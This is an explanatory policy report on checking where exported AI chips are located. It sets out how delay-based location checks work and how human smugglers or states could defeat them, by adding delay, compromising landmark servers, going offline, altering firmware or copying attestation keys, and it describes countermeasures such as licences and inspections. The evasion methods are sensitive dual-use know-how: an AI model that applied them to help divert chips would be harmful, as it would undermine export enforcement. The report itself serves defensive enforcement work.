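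For false locations in North America, the attack typically put the estimated position 1,143 km from where the cheat wanted it, or 671 km if he knew exactly how the servers converted delay into distance. Even so, it moved the estimate across a border quite often. The three machines in Canada succeeded in appearing to be in the United States in 65% of attempts without this knowledge and 89% with it.

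Added delay can only enlarge the discs, so the attack also enlarges their overlap, which the verifier can check. Gill and colleagues tried rejecting any result with an overlap of more than a million square kilometres, about the size of Texas and California combined. Under this rule, only 36% of the simpler attacks escaped detection, but 74% of attempts to move less than 1,000 km did. The better-informed cheat used longer delays and was caught more often, with 83% of his results rejected.

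Brass and Aarne summarise the attack as a move of up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection, which makes it seem more accurate than it was. The 1,000 km is the distance the cheat was trying to move, and the simpler attack typically missed its target by about 700 metres for every kilometre attempted. Short moves, which matter most for border sites, are both the most accurate and the hardest to detect. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot later found, in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (2017), that the overlap test was less reliable than these earlier results suggested. They also found that cheats could make unprotected pings look faster, which fresh, unpredictable challenges prevent.

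Delay helps a smuggler only if the verifier accepts chips that could be on the permitted side without ruling out the forbidden side. Suppose chips in Kaliningrad, Russia, respond slowly enough that they could be anywhere within several hundred kilometres. They pass if the verifier only checks whether they could be in Gdansk, Poland, but they fail if the verifier has to rule out Russia, because they could also be in Russia, Belarus or Sweden.

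A strict time limit tests whether the chip could be in Russia. Added delay only makes the discs of possible locations bigger, so it can never remove Russia from the area where they overlap. Brass and Aarne recommend a hard limit for this reason.

Longer moves are harder to disguise, even against a position estimate. To make it plausible that a chip in South Africa is in Canada, the operator would have to delay all its replies so much that it could be almost anywhere, or delay them selectively and keep the false position consistent for months. Brass and Aarne think a determined state could do the latter, but that buying chips registered nearby would usually be easier.

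Gill and colleagues point out that a chip outside the area covered by the landmark servers can't appear to be inside it by adding delay, because it would have to look closer to all of them. They therefore advise putting the servers in the region the verifier wants to protect, which for export controls means the permitted countries.

Route checks are more useful against selective delay than against invented routers. If all traffic to a data centre passes through one gateway, the stretch from the gateway to the chip should take about the same time whichever server sent the challenge. Selective delay makes that stretch look short for one server and long for another. The verifier can flag the difference and use the shortest time for every server.

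### What if a landmark server reports false times?

A cheat who controls a landmark server can report whatever time he likes, so he doesn't need a private line or a delay. *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for cloud storage, where a customer wants to know that a company keeps backup copies in the places it promised. In its experiment, which Brass and Aarne cite, control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

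That would be more than enough for Gdansk, but taking control of a third of a large network would be difficult. The attacker needs that many servers because honest measurements from the others pull the estimate back. A strict time limit works better against deliberate delay but can be worse against compromised servers. If officials clear a chip after one fast reply, the attacker needs only one compromised server, and the chip can be any distance away.

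Sheng and colleagues' system uses fault-tolerant estimation, which ignores some of the tightest distance limits so that a few dishonest servers can't decide the result. Near a border, however, the tightest limits are the useful ones. If Gdansk has one landmark server and the verifier ignores it, the next closest might be in Warsaw, too far away to rule out Kaliningrad. Each border city would need at least two servers so that officials could require two fast replies, and preferably three or more so that they could still do so if one broke down.

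False reports can also contradict other measurements. A chip next to the server in Gdansk should usually take about as long to answer Warsaw as that server does. If the Gdansk server reports a delay of 1 millisecond for the chip, but the delay measured from Warsaw is 60 milliseconds for the chip and only 8 for the server, one of the measurements is probably wrong. An honest chip with a bad route to Warsaw could also produce this mismatch, so officials would need to investigate before accusing anybody.

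Brass and Aarne worry most about servers inside a restricted country, where local intelligence agents could physically access them. This is one reason not to put landmarks in China, even though they would make position estimates there more precise. A server in a Polish or Taiwanese border city is safer, but a hostile state could still reach it more easily than one in Virginia, and each added server gives an attacker another target.

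The proposed protections are fairly ordinary. Brass and Aarne would lock the servers in caged racks and allow them to run only the few programs they need. The design document adds remote attestation, which would require the servers to prove they are running the approved measurement software. It also recommends spreading the network across several providers, mainly to make it harder to knock offline. In a border city, this would also limit a dishonest employee at one hosting company to only one of the local servers.

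## What happens if a smuggled chip never answers?

A smuggler who can't make a distant chip look close can stop it from answering. He takes the chips out of the data centre in Kuala Lumpur, installs them in Shenzhen and blocks the landmark servers' challenges at the firewall. Without a reply, the servers can't measure a round-trip time, so they can't limit where the chips could be. The chips still run at full speed because they don't need to pass the check to work.

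Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, calls taking chips offline "comparatively easy" but says it would raise red flags. A disconnected chip no longer provides evidence that it hasn't been smuggled, though disconnection alone doesn't prove smuggling. A missing response is a more useful warning when few legitimately held chips also stop responding, and when somebody investigates quickly.

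### Can an AI data centre run without an outside connection?

Training a large model takes a very fast network, but only between the chips inside the building. The operator can bring in the training data on disks. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 80 terabytes at four bytes a token, which fits on a few large hard drives. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes a parameter, so an engineer could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

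Some work is less convenient offline. A model learning to use websites needs the websites or good copies of them, and engineers are used to downloading new code whenever they want. A well-organised operator can bring in most of this material through a separate machine. Internal use is easier still, because a company's or ministry's staff can query a model over a private network.

The operator could keep the chips online and block only the landmark servers' messages, then rent the chips to customers over the internet as usual. A commercial smuggler would probably do this. A covert programme has more reason to cut the other connections too, because a connected chip can accidentally expose its location, as happened when Lava found the B300s' monitoring pages at Chinese addresses.

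An operator who really disconnects can't serve outside customers, which rules out most commercial cloud business. He can still download updates elsewhere and carry them in, but they will arrive late, and any update that needs a live connection to Nvidia won't work. He probably can't use the warranty either, because returning a faulty chip would reveal its serial number. He therefore needs spare chips and his own repair staff, both of which a state could easily afford.

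### What does silence reveal?

A chip's failure to answer is suspicious only if officials expected a reply. To expect one, they need a list of the exported chips and their buyers, and a rule requiring each buyer to keep its chips answering. The buyer must then account for a missing chip, even if nobody can show where it went. Without the rule, a buyer can say it uninstalled optional software. A failure to answer also means little for chips that the rule exempts, such as those installed abroad before it took effect.

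When a chip goes missing, officials can trace it to its last known buyer. If the buyer was a shell company, they may find an empty office, but they still learn which distributor supplied the company and which country the chips passed through. Burga would use this information to revise the list of countries that face tighter limits.

Suppose exporters have sold 10,000 chips that must report their location, and 200 stop reporting. Of these, 150 have broken down, lost their connection or gone into storage, and smugglers have taken the other 50. An official who picks one of the 10,000 chips at random has a 0.5% chance of finding a smuggled one. Picking from the 200 that stopped reporting raises the chance to 25%, but three out of four enquiries will still go to honest owners.

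The result depends heavily on the rate of honest outages, here about 1.5%. The table varies only the number of silent honest chips and keeps the number of smuggled chips at 50.

| Honest chips silent | Smuggled chips silent | Share of silent chips that are smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 77% |
| 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 1,500 | 50 | 3% |

Officials could reasonably treat every silent chip as a suspected diversion if there were 15 ordinary outages, but with 1,500 they would spend nearly all their time on network faults and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

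The amount of smuggling also matters. According to Infobae, Nvidia describes the diversion that authorities and journalists have found as insignificant. If smugglers had taken only five of the 10,000 chips, and 150 others didn't answer, smuggled chips would again make up about 3% of the silent ones. Nvidia presumably knows how often the 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence stop reporting. Publishing that figure would help Congress judge how many false alarms to expect.

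Waiting also helps officials tell smuggled chips from faulty ones, because most faults get repaired. Suppose that of the 150 silent chips that were not smuggled, 110 come back within a week, another 30 within three months, and ten never. After a week, 90 chips are still silent and 56% of them are smuggled. After three months the share is 83%, but the smuggler has had three months to use the chips. It therefore makes more sense to send an enquiry after a week and save any penalty for later.

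The pattern of missing responses may also help identify smuggling. Fifty chips from one new buyer that stop responding on the same day are more suspicious than 50 scattered across 40 data centres. A power cut can take a whole building offline at once, but an honest operator can usually restore the connection or invite someone to inspect the chips.

### Broken, boxed, resold and air-gapped chips

A smuggler could try to hide his chips among genuine failures by persuading data centres to report an extra 1% of their chips as broken each year and ship those chips to China. A site with 10,000 chips would supply 100 a year. To get 20,000 chips in a year, a covert programme would need accomplices in charge of two million, so this method works much better for a small programme than for a large one. Officials could make this kind of smuggling harder by requiring owners to return dead chips or prove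 that they had destroyed them.

Storage is a better excuse for silence, because a chip in a box has no power and an honest buyer may wait months for a building or an electricity connection. IAPS acknowledges that delay checks reveal little about chips that are being shipped or warehoused. This is a serious gap, because chips often pass through several companies before anybody switches them on. One remedy would be to set a deadline for the first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and inspect any chips that miss it.

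Officials can also lose track of a chip after a lawful resale. If the registry still names the old owner, they will question the wrong company when the chip stops answering. The seller could remain responsible until the new owner has registered the chip and it has answered from its new address.

Chips in air-gapped data centres never respond because they are kept off the internet, so checking them would depend on the on-site audits that the Chip Security Act allows. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act only calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a known date. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants random or very short-notice inspections, as in nuclear verification, so that operators can't move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

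Random timing helps because a company never has a period that it knows to be safe, but it doesn't shorten the average wait. If inspectors come once a year on average and are equally likely to come on any day, a company that ships its chips the day after an audit can still expect to wait a year for the next one, though it faces an 8% chance of a visit in the first month. To shorten the average wait, Commerce would have to pay for more visits.

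### From a missing reply to an inspection

IAPS proposes using delay checks to detect anomalies, then following up with a video or on-site inspection. In practice, the landmark servers would probably keep sending challenges for a few days in case the fault was temporary. Then somebody would contact the owner, who might report a broken router and fix it. If the chips still did not respond and the explanation was weak, an auditor could ask for a video tour, and then a visit.

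Commerce might not be involved in the early steps. The bill that the House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make owners report failed checks to BIS, but the June text lets the rule omit that duty. Both versions leave the time allowed for checks and repairs before reporting to be set in the rule. A period of 90 days would be more than most honest operators need, and it would help a smuggler considerably.

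On a video tour, the auditor tells the operator where to point the camera and which serial numbers to show. This costs much less than a flight to Malaysia, but IAPS warns that an operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Asking a chip to sign a random number during the call wouldn't solve the problem, because the operator could forward the number to the real chip in Shenzhen. A landmark server would have to time the reply, and if the timing showed that the chip was in the right place, the video tour would be unnecessary.

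Even an in-person visit can fail if the inspectors only look at boxes and labels. The clearest example is the alleged Super Micro scheme, which involved replica servers. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

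When the manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. They had organised a team on site to set up the replicas, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors say the group reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing for that visit by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. These are allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

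Smuggled chips can be in use for months before anybody acts. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by Burga's figures, that would buy about 20,000 chips, or fewer after allowing for the rest of each server. The manufacturer's audit came about three months after the shipments, the Commerce inspection about seven months after, and the first arrests about ten months after, in March 2026. If the buyers installed the servers promptly, they had most of a year to train models on them before the arrests, which did not switch the servers off.

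A delay check might have helped, since a replica can't answer a challenge. But the company claimed to be storing the servers, so officials might not have expected any answer. With a 60-day deadline for the first reply, the missing servers would have triggered an alarm by mid-July at the latest, a month before the audit. Inspectors would also have had a reason to open the boxes and switch some servers on.

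These follow-ups need staff. If the example is scaled up from 10,000 chips to a million, 20,000 will be silent, 15,000 of them for innocent reasons. Even at 20 chips per enquiry, that means 1,000 enquiries. The ten extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate are meant for other work, mainly regulations, licences and reports. IAPS thinks that even the administration's $450 million request for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the bureau's resource gap. Exporters, or the private auditors that IAPS recommends, would probably have to handle most of the early enquiries.

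### Could an operating licence make silence costly?

An operating licence would make a chip stop or slow down unless it regularly received permission to continue. The chipmaker or a regulator would sign a short message specifying the chip and how long the permission lasted. The chip would check the signature using a public key stored inside it. If the licence ran out before a new one arrived, the chip's firmware would limit its performance.

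The chip would need a reliable way to tell when the licence had expired. The owner controls the server's clock and could keep setting it back, so the chip would need a protected clock of its own or a protected count of the hours it had run.

Burga suggests "offline renewable licensing", which would let an air-gapped data centre bring in licence renewals on a disk. The issuer would still need evidence of where the chip was, because otherwise a front company in Kuala Lumpur could collect the renewals and email them to Shenzhen. A connected chip could pass a delay check before each renewal, but an air-gapped one would need an inspection.

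With a 90-day licence, a smuggler who moved a chip right after a renewal would get 90 days of normal use. That is much less than the ten months between the alleged shipments and the arrests, and the servers could still run after the arrests. The limit holds only if the owner can't alter the firmware that enforces it.

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill with rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting up. The bill he now plans for next year would require a chip to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

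If "connect" means only joining an outside network, a smuggler can avoid the licence check by keeping the chip offline, as he can now. Blocking an unlicensed chip from booting, as Foster proposed in 2025, would prevent this. The licence would also have to expire while the chip was running, or the operator could leave the machine switched on for months.

Under Burga's milder version, an unlicensed chip would have much less bandwidth for communicating with other chips. It would be far less useful for training large models but might still be adequate for smaller jobs. He also prefers incentives to a blanket requirement. Under his proposal, a firm in a higher-risk country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence if the chips had approved security features, but only 200 if they didn't. Those quotas were part of the Biden-era export rule that the Trump administration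 decided to rescind, but BIS could offer similar incentives under another rule.

He would have made location checks a route to certification after 60 days, and performance limits after ten months. But he warns that some security features may need years of research, and that requiring them too early could force companies to install features that aren't commercially ready. Smugglers also have no reason to install firmware that adds a licence to chips they already have. For the next few years, quick inspections and a deadline for the first reply would probably achieve more.

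### Who could switch the chips off?

Nvidia's security objection applies more strongly to licences than to pings. The company has said that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only dangerous vulnerabilities, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A licence that customers know about and experts can inspect is not a secret backdoor, but it could still contain a flaw that let an attacker disable chips. Hackers would also have good reason to go after the issuer's signing key, which a covert programme could use to write licences for its own smuggled chips.

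An expiring licence is safer than a remote off switch if an attacker breaks into the issuer's systems, because the issuer doesn't need the power to stop a working chip immediately. The attacker could block renewals, but chips would keep working until their current licences ran out. Their operators would have that time to notice and find another way to renew.

The same delay protects honest customers from ordinary outages. If chips renew a 90-day licence every 30 days, the issuer has at least 60 days to repair a fault before any chip is affected. With a one-day licence, an outage lasting a day could stop data centres around the world. A shorter licence gives a smuggler less use of the chip but makes outages more dangerous. Slowing a chip when its licence expires, instead of stopping it, would reduce the harm, although the slowdown could still disrupt a hospital or bank that relied on the chip.

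Customers' trust is harder to protect with engineering. Transformer describes the argument that foreign governments may distrust tracked chips and turn away from American technology. A licence would give them a better reason to turn away, because Washington could refuse to renew it during a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. A government planning to run public services on Nvidia chips would have to take that risk seriously, whatever the contract promised. This is probably the strongest objection to licences, and it gets stronger as competing chips improve.

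The June text of the Chip Security Act neither requires nor forbids kill switches. Burga argues that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets BIS attach conditions to exports. If he is right, Commerce might be able to require operating licences for sales to high-risk buyers without waiting for Foster's bill. If it did this soon after the Chip Security Act passed, it would anger customers who had heard supporters promise that the act ruled out kill switches.

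## Can altered firmware or stolen keys make the check report a false location?

A relay fails against signed replies because only the real chip can make the signature. That holds as long as the chip keeps its key secret and runs Nvidia's firmware. A smuggler has the chip in his own building, where he can try to extract the key or alter the firmware.

Each reply depends on an agent (a program on the customer's server that passes messages along), the GPU's firmware and the attestation key. The owner can change the agent at any time but gains little by doing so. Altered firmware would be much more serious, because one version could work on every chip of the same model. A copied key completely defeats the check for the chip it came from.

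### The agent on the customer's server

An owner could rewrite the agent so that it always reports Kuala Lumpur. The false report has no effect if the landmark server times a reply that the GPU has signed, because the server then doesn't use the agent's report. The rewritten agent can still delay or block the reply, or falsify anything the GPU doesn't sign, such as an IP address or the number of chips in the building.

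The agent matters more if the chip has to work out its own location, for example to decide whether it may run. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus warns that the owner of a private data centre can impersonate the servers the chip is trying to reach. The chip would then wrongly calculate that it was 5 milliseconds from a Google server. He proposes that the chip also authenticate the servers' messages.

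### The chip's firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip's control processors. An owner who replaced it could make the chip send a helper in Kuala Lumpur the secrets needed to pass the timed exchange. Signed firmware and secure start-up are meant to prevent this.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how the H100 checks its firmware from patents, Nvidia's published code and their own measurements. When the GPU powers on, its small control processors start one after another, and the chip checks Nvidia's signature on their firmware before running it. Altered firmware has no valid signature, so it shouldn't run.

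The chip also produces a signed attestation report with 64 records, which include hashes (short digital summaries) of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares these with Nvidia's list of approved values. A landmark server could therefore reject a chip running unapproved firmware, even if the chip had somehow started.

An old version of the firmware may have a genuine signature and a known flaw. The usual defence is a counter in the chip that only goes up and blocks any version below its current value (Petrie, 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*). But if the owner never installs the fixed version, the counter doesn't move, and the owner can exploit the flaw indefinitely. A landmark server can still refuse replies from outdated firmware.

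Petrie also warns that a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, or a corrupt employee, could make altered firmware look legitimate. He suggests that several regulators sign each operating licence, so that one stolen key isn't enough. Nvidia could protect its firmware in a similar way.

Outsiders can't easily judge how good these defences are, because most of the system is secret. With the H100's protected mode switched on, Gu and colleagues could still read non-zero values at 1,042 addresses in the GPU's control registers, and they want Nvidia to explain what those registers do. The flaws they list mostly leak information about traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and none exposes the attestation key.

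### Why a copied key defeats the check

If a smuggler copies the key, he can put it in an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur and run the chip offline in Shenzhen. The computer receives the fresh number, signs it and replies within a millisecond or two. The signature is valid, and the check correctly measures the distance to the computer instead of the chip. More landmark servers would only confirm the false location. Distance bounding wouldn't help either, since the computer can do everything the protocol requires of the chip.

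A copied key would also weaken inspections that rely on a powered-on chip proving its identity, because a replica server with a small computer inside could pass that test. To expose the replica, inspectors would have to make it run a workload that needs an H100's computing power.

Someone in possession of a processor can expose a secret of this kind, as researchers have shown on one generation of AMD's server processors (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). These are not AI chips, and a patch has since closed the initial weakness. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think existing AI chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, though they say it is hard to be confident. Their main reason is that the chips don't appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing.

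A cheater who has the chips can work on them in private for months, and nobody sees his failed attempts. He can sacrifice a few to learn how the rest work, or run the whole stock offline while he waits for somebody else to publish a flaw. The designer has to finish the hardware defences before the sale and can't fix them once the chip is abroad.

Nvidia designed its protections to let customers run sensitive work on a cloud company's machines without having to trust the company, not to stop smugglers. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model includes a hostile host who loads other firmware or removes the GPU, but it excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which are difficult and very likely to ruin the chip. That risk gives some protection here, because a smuggler needs both the key to fake the chip's location and a chip that still works.

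### Does one exposed key compromise one chip or many?

Stealing one chip's key usually compromises only that chip. The factory burns a different secret into each H100, and the chip derives its attestation key from that secret and from measurements of its firmware. A smuggler with 20,000 chips therefore needs 20,000 keys. If extracting each key took a day at a workstation, the work would take about five and a half years with ten workstations, or under seven months with 100. Petrie gives priority to stopping attacks that a cheat can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and thinks attacks that need expensive equipment or delicate work on each chip would be hard to apply reliably at that scale.

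If a whole generation of chips shares a flaw, each additional key could be much easier to extract. The AMD demonstration involved a flaw of this kind, although each processor still had its own secret.

The keys that Nvidia uses to certify its chips are another shared weakness. Anyone who stole one could issue a certificate linking a smuggled chip's serial number to a new key of their own, without touching the chip. The landmark servers could guard against this by keeping a list of the public key each chip had when it was sold and rejecting any other.

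### Revoking a key and noticing a copy

When the verifier learns that a key has been copied, it can stop accepting that key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls such revocation a common feature of cryptographic systems and says it keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent vulnerability. Brass and Aarne's paper for IAPS describes a similar measure for mobile phones, in which the network refuses to register a phone whose identity number is on a list of stolen phones. Software that checks an H100's attestation already queries an Nvidia service to confirm that the chip's certificates are still valid.

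Revoking a copied key stops the computer in Kuala Lumpur from answering for the smuggled chip, so the owner has to explain why a chip is missing, but the smuggled chip can still be used. Revocation works only after somebody has discovered the copied key. If a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, revoking every key would leave honest owners unable to pass the check.

A firmware update can sometimes replace the keys instead. AMD's processors derive a different key for each firmware version, and a thief who has the key for one version can't calculate the key for the next. But in the AMD demonstration, the researchers obtained the secret used to derive all the keys, so they could forge reports for any version. An update can't change a secret burned into the chip at the factory, so the verifier would have to stop trusting the affected chips or accept the risk.

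If a key is used in two distant places at around the same time, it has probably been copied. Suppose servers in Kuala Lumpur and Dallas each receive a reply signed with the same key within 2 milliseconds of sending a challenge, on the same afternoon. At least one of those replies didn't come from the chip. Operators of landmark servers could detect this automatically if they shared their records. A careful smuggler would avoid this detection by never letting the real chip reply.

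IAPS has proposed a check against ordinary smuggling that would also help here. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If the data centre still answered with a chip's key while the chip was at the embassy, somebody must have copied the key. If 10% of a site's chips were really in Shenzhen, a request for 20 chips would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The smuggler could try to fly a requested chip back before the deadline, but he would have to get it through customs and hope that embassy staff found no signs of tampering.

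Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt an honest data centre much. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. IAPS suggests starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Identifying a chip by its behaviour

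The verifier could also identify a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) told apart devices with identical hardware and software by tiny speed differences between each GPU's processing units, with only the access a website has to the GPU.

Tee and Happel want to use such a fingerprint to secure location checks. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run a program on it with many secret random seeds and record the results. Later, a landmark server would send one of the seeds, and the chip would have to return the matching fingerprint. The seed changes the delays in each round of the race between the GPU's processing units, and also which units compete. The program runs many rounds because a single one gives too little information.

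They tested the fingerprinting method on 24 H200s rented through the cloud provider Vast.ai, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of the ten runs as the factory record and the other two as the later check, and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. The closest match in the records belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the check twice and used the better match, it was right every time, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. A separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds showed that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, so a recorded answer to an old seed shouldn't pass as the answer to a new one.

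This is a good result for a first experiment, which matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 records. In a location check, though, the server would already know which chip was supposed to be answering, and would have to decide whether the fingerprint was close enough to that chip's record. Tee and Happel don't report how often this test would wrongly accept or reject a chip. They found that the same GPU occasionally gave quite different results from one run to the next, and they expect to need more fingerprints per chip as the number of chips grows.

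They also did not test whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, ageing or a change of temperature. Alpay and Alpay found that a different fingerprint, based on memory delays, barely changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090. They also told two GPUs apart without error, but these were different models, which are easier to tell apart than two H200s.

If the server used a new seed every week for five years, and the factory ran each seed eight times at 2.9 seconds a run, recording a chip's fingerprints would take about 1.7 hours. With a new seed every day, it would take nearly 12 hours. Chips already sold would have to be recorded with the owner's help, and a chip already in Shenzhen would presumably have no record.

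The fingerprinting program is too slow to measure distance, so a separate, faster exchange would have to do that. A smuggler could cheat by having a computer in Kuala Lumpur use the copied key for the fast exchange, then forward the seed to the real chip in Shenzhen. Fingerprinting would still force the smuggler to keep the chip connected and available to answer, which is a drawback for a covert programme trying to stay offline.

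Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method fails if a cheat can simulate the chip quickly enough. They can't rule this out, because they developed their fingerprinting program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the chip's internals. They recommend repeated attempts to break the program, and a stock of different ones, so that a cheat who had defeated the known programs could still be caught by a new one.

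### Which replies need new hardware?

| Reply | New hardware? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking keys | No | H100 attestation already supports it |
| Looking for one identity in two places | No | No published estimate; needs shared records |
| Random returns | No | About a year, according to IAPS |
| Fingerprinting | No | Still at the research stage |
| Tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips | Yes | 1–2 years to develop, then a year to produce and fit (Scher and Thiergart) |
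| New chips with better-protected keys | Yes | At least 2 years (Scher and Thiergart); 2–4 years (Petrie) |

The times given for new hardware are counted from the start of serious work, and it would then take more than another year for new chips to make up a large share of those in use. A retrofit could be quicker because it adds a separate security processor, which can be much simpler than an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes combining such a processor with an enclosure, but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

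Tamper-evident packaging, such as a seal that breaks when somebody opens the casing, is simpler but useful only if an inspector sees it, and the owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen won't show it to one. An enclosure that erased the key when opened would protect the check without an inspector, because no key would be left to copy. The chip might still run, but it could no longer answer the check from any location. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which tampering could destroy the chip itself, which would deny the smuggler its computing power. Honest owners would need convincing that a clumsy repair wouldn't destroy their chips too.

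The manufacturer can build stronger protection into every new chip, but fitting enclosures to existing chips requires physical access to each one. Somebody would have to find the smuggled chips first.

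## What changes when the cheater is a state bound by a treaty?

Export enforcers need to know whether a chip has left the countries where it may lawfully be. The nearest forbidden place is often hundreds of kilometres away, so a time limit of several milliseconds can rule it out. A treaty on AI computing might require chips to be located much more precisely. Suppose two states agree to declare their large data centres and let each other check what happens there. A state that wanted to cheat could remove chips from a declared site and run them somewhere else in the same country, perhaps 50 km away, without needing a shell company or false customs papers.

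Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. They therefore want verification and enforcement to make cheating enormously harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

### Fifty kilometres is half a millisecond

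Put the landmark server in the same building as the declared chips, so that the distance between them is close to zero. If the state moves a chip 50 km away, the distance formula gives an extra round-trip time of at least 50/100, or 0.5 milliseconds. To notice the move, the verifier needs a time limit that satisfies:

slowest honest reply < time limit < fastest possible processing time + 0.5 ms

Half a millisecond of uncertainty about signing time would use up the whole margin. Distance bounding would be safer at this range because it leaves the signature out of the timed part of the exchange.

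The state could also use a radio link, which is faster than fibre, and the hidden site could be closer than 50 km.

| Distance to the hidden site | Extra RTT over fibre | Extra RTT by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.5 ms | 0.33 ms |
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 0.067 ms |
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | 0.0067 ms |

At 1 km, ordinary variation inside the server could hide the move.

The margin shrinks quickly if the landmark server is outside the building. If the server is r km from the declared site, the hidden site that is hardest to detect lies in the same direction, only 50 − r km from the server. An honest reply travels r km each way, which leaves (50 − 2r)/100 milliseconds for everything else. That is 0.3 milliseconds for a server 10 km away and zero for one 25 km away.

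Using several servers around the site makes a hidden site easier to detect, since moving closer to one server means moving further from another. With three evenly spaced servers, each 100 km from the declared site, moving the chips in any direction would add at least 0.32 milliseconds to the round trip to at least one server. But the test would work only if detours and queues added less than 0.32 milliseconds to honest replies, and they add more than 5 milliseconds on the route between Tokyo and Osaka.

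Placing a server within 10 km of every point in China would take more than 30,000 servers, which is impractical. But a treaty would give the verifier a list of declared sites, and only those would need servers nearby. Two servers at each of 1,000 sites would cost about $50 million a year, using the earlier estimate of $25,000 per server.

Measurements from further away are too imprecise to rely on. Alpay and Alpay used public probes to locate two rented GPUs, and even with honest operators, the measurements placed only one within 50 km of its declared data centre.

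### What a state controls

A smuggler has to work around networks and officials that he doesn't control. Inside its own territory, a state controls most of them.

The route checks that might expose a smuggler's private line depend on records from internet providers and exchange points. A state can order those companies to supply false records. It can also slow the traffic between landmark servers during calibration, which makes the verifier draw its discs too small. Limits based on the speed of light would still hold.

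A government can run its own fibre over 50 km of its own land, so no outside carrier would have a record of a lease. The verifier therefore has to assume that a hidden chip has an almost perfect connection.

Any landmark server close enough to be useful will probably also be on the state's territory, within reach of its agents. They might not have to break into it, because the exchange measures only the distance between the server and the chip. If the state moved both to the hidden site, the RTT would stay the same. Somebody therefore has to verify the server's location too.

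A state that holds chips for years has time to extract their attestation keys, but it may not need to. If it directs the company that designs the chips or the factory that makes them, it can copy every key before anyone switches the chips on.

Inspectors would have trouble finding such a deception in the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that there is no known way to confirm that a finished advanced chip matches its design without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors could take dozens of chips apart, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the rest match the design.

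A state that makes its own chips can also leave some of them out of the registry. Under export controls, Nvidia at least has a record of what it sold. An unregistered chip from a domestic factory has no key that a landmark server would recognise, and nobody expects it to respond. A delay check can help show that declared chips are in their declared locations, but it can't find undeclared chips.

### What the treaty studies rely on instead

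*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper of July 2025, gives a verifier two separate tasks: accounting for the use of known data centres, and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence, and sensors that measure things like power use.

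According to the paper, without a major effort that might mean replacing millions of chips, the chips' own security features will probably have flaws that nobody can repair and that a state could exploit. The paper also says existing features might turn out to be good enough. It draws on 18 expert interviews but had not been formally peer reviewed.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include chip location tracking as one of ten methods. They think it needs further hardware research, would cover only newly made chips, and might fail against a sophisticated state that disabled the tracking or faked the location. IAPS was more optimistic, perhaps partly because it was mainly trying to catch smugglers. It thought a firmware update could probably add delay checks to existing chips.

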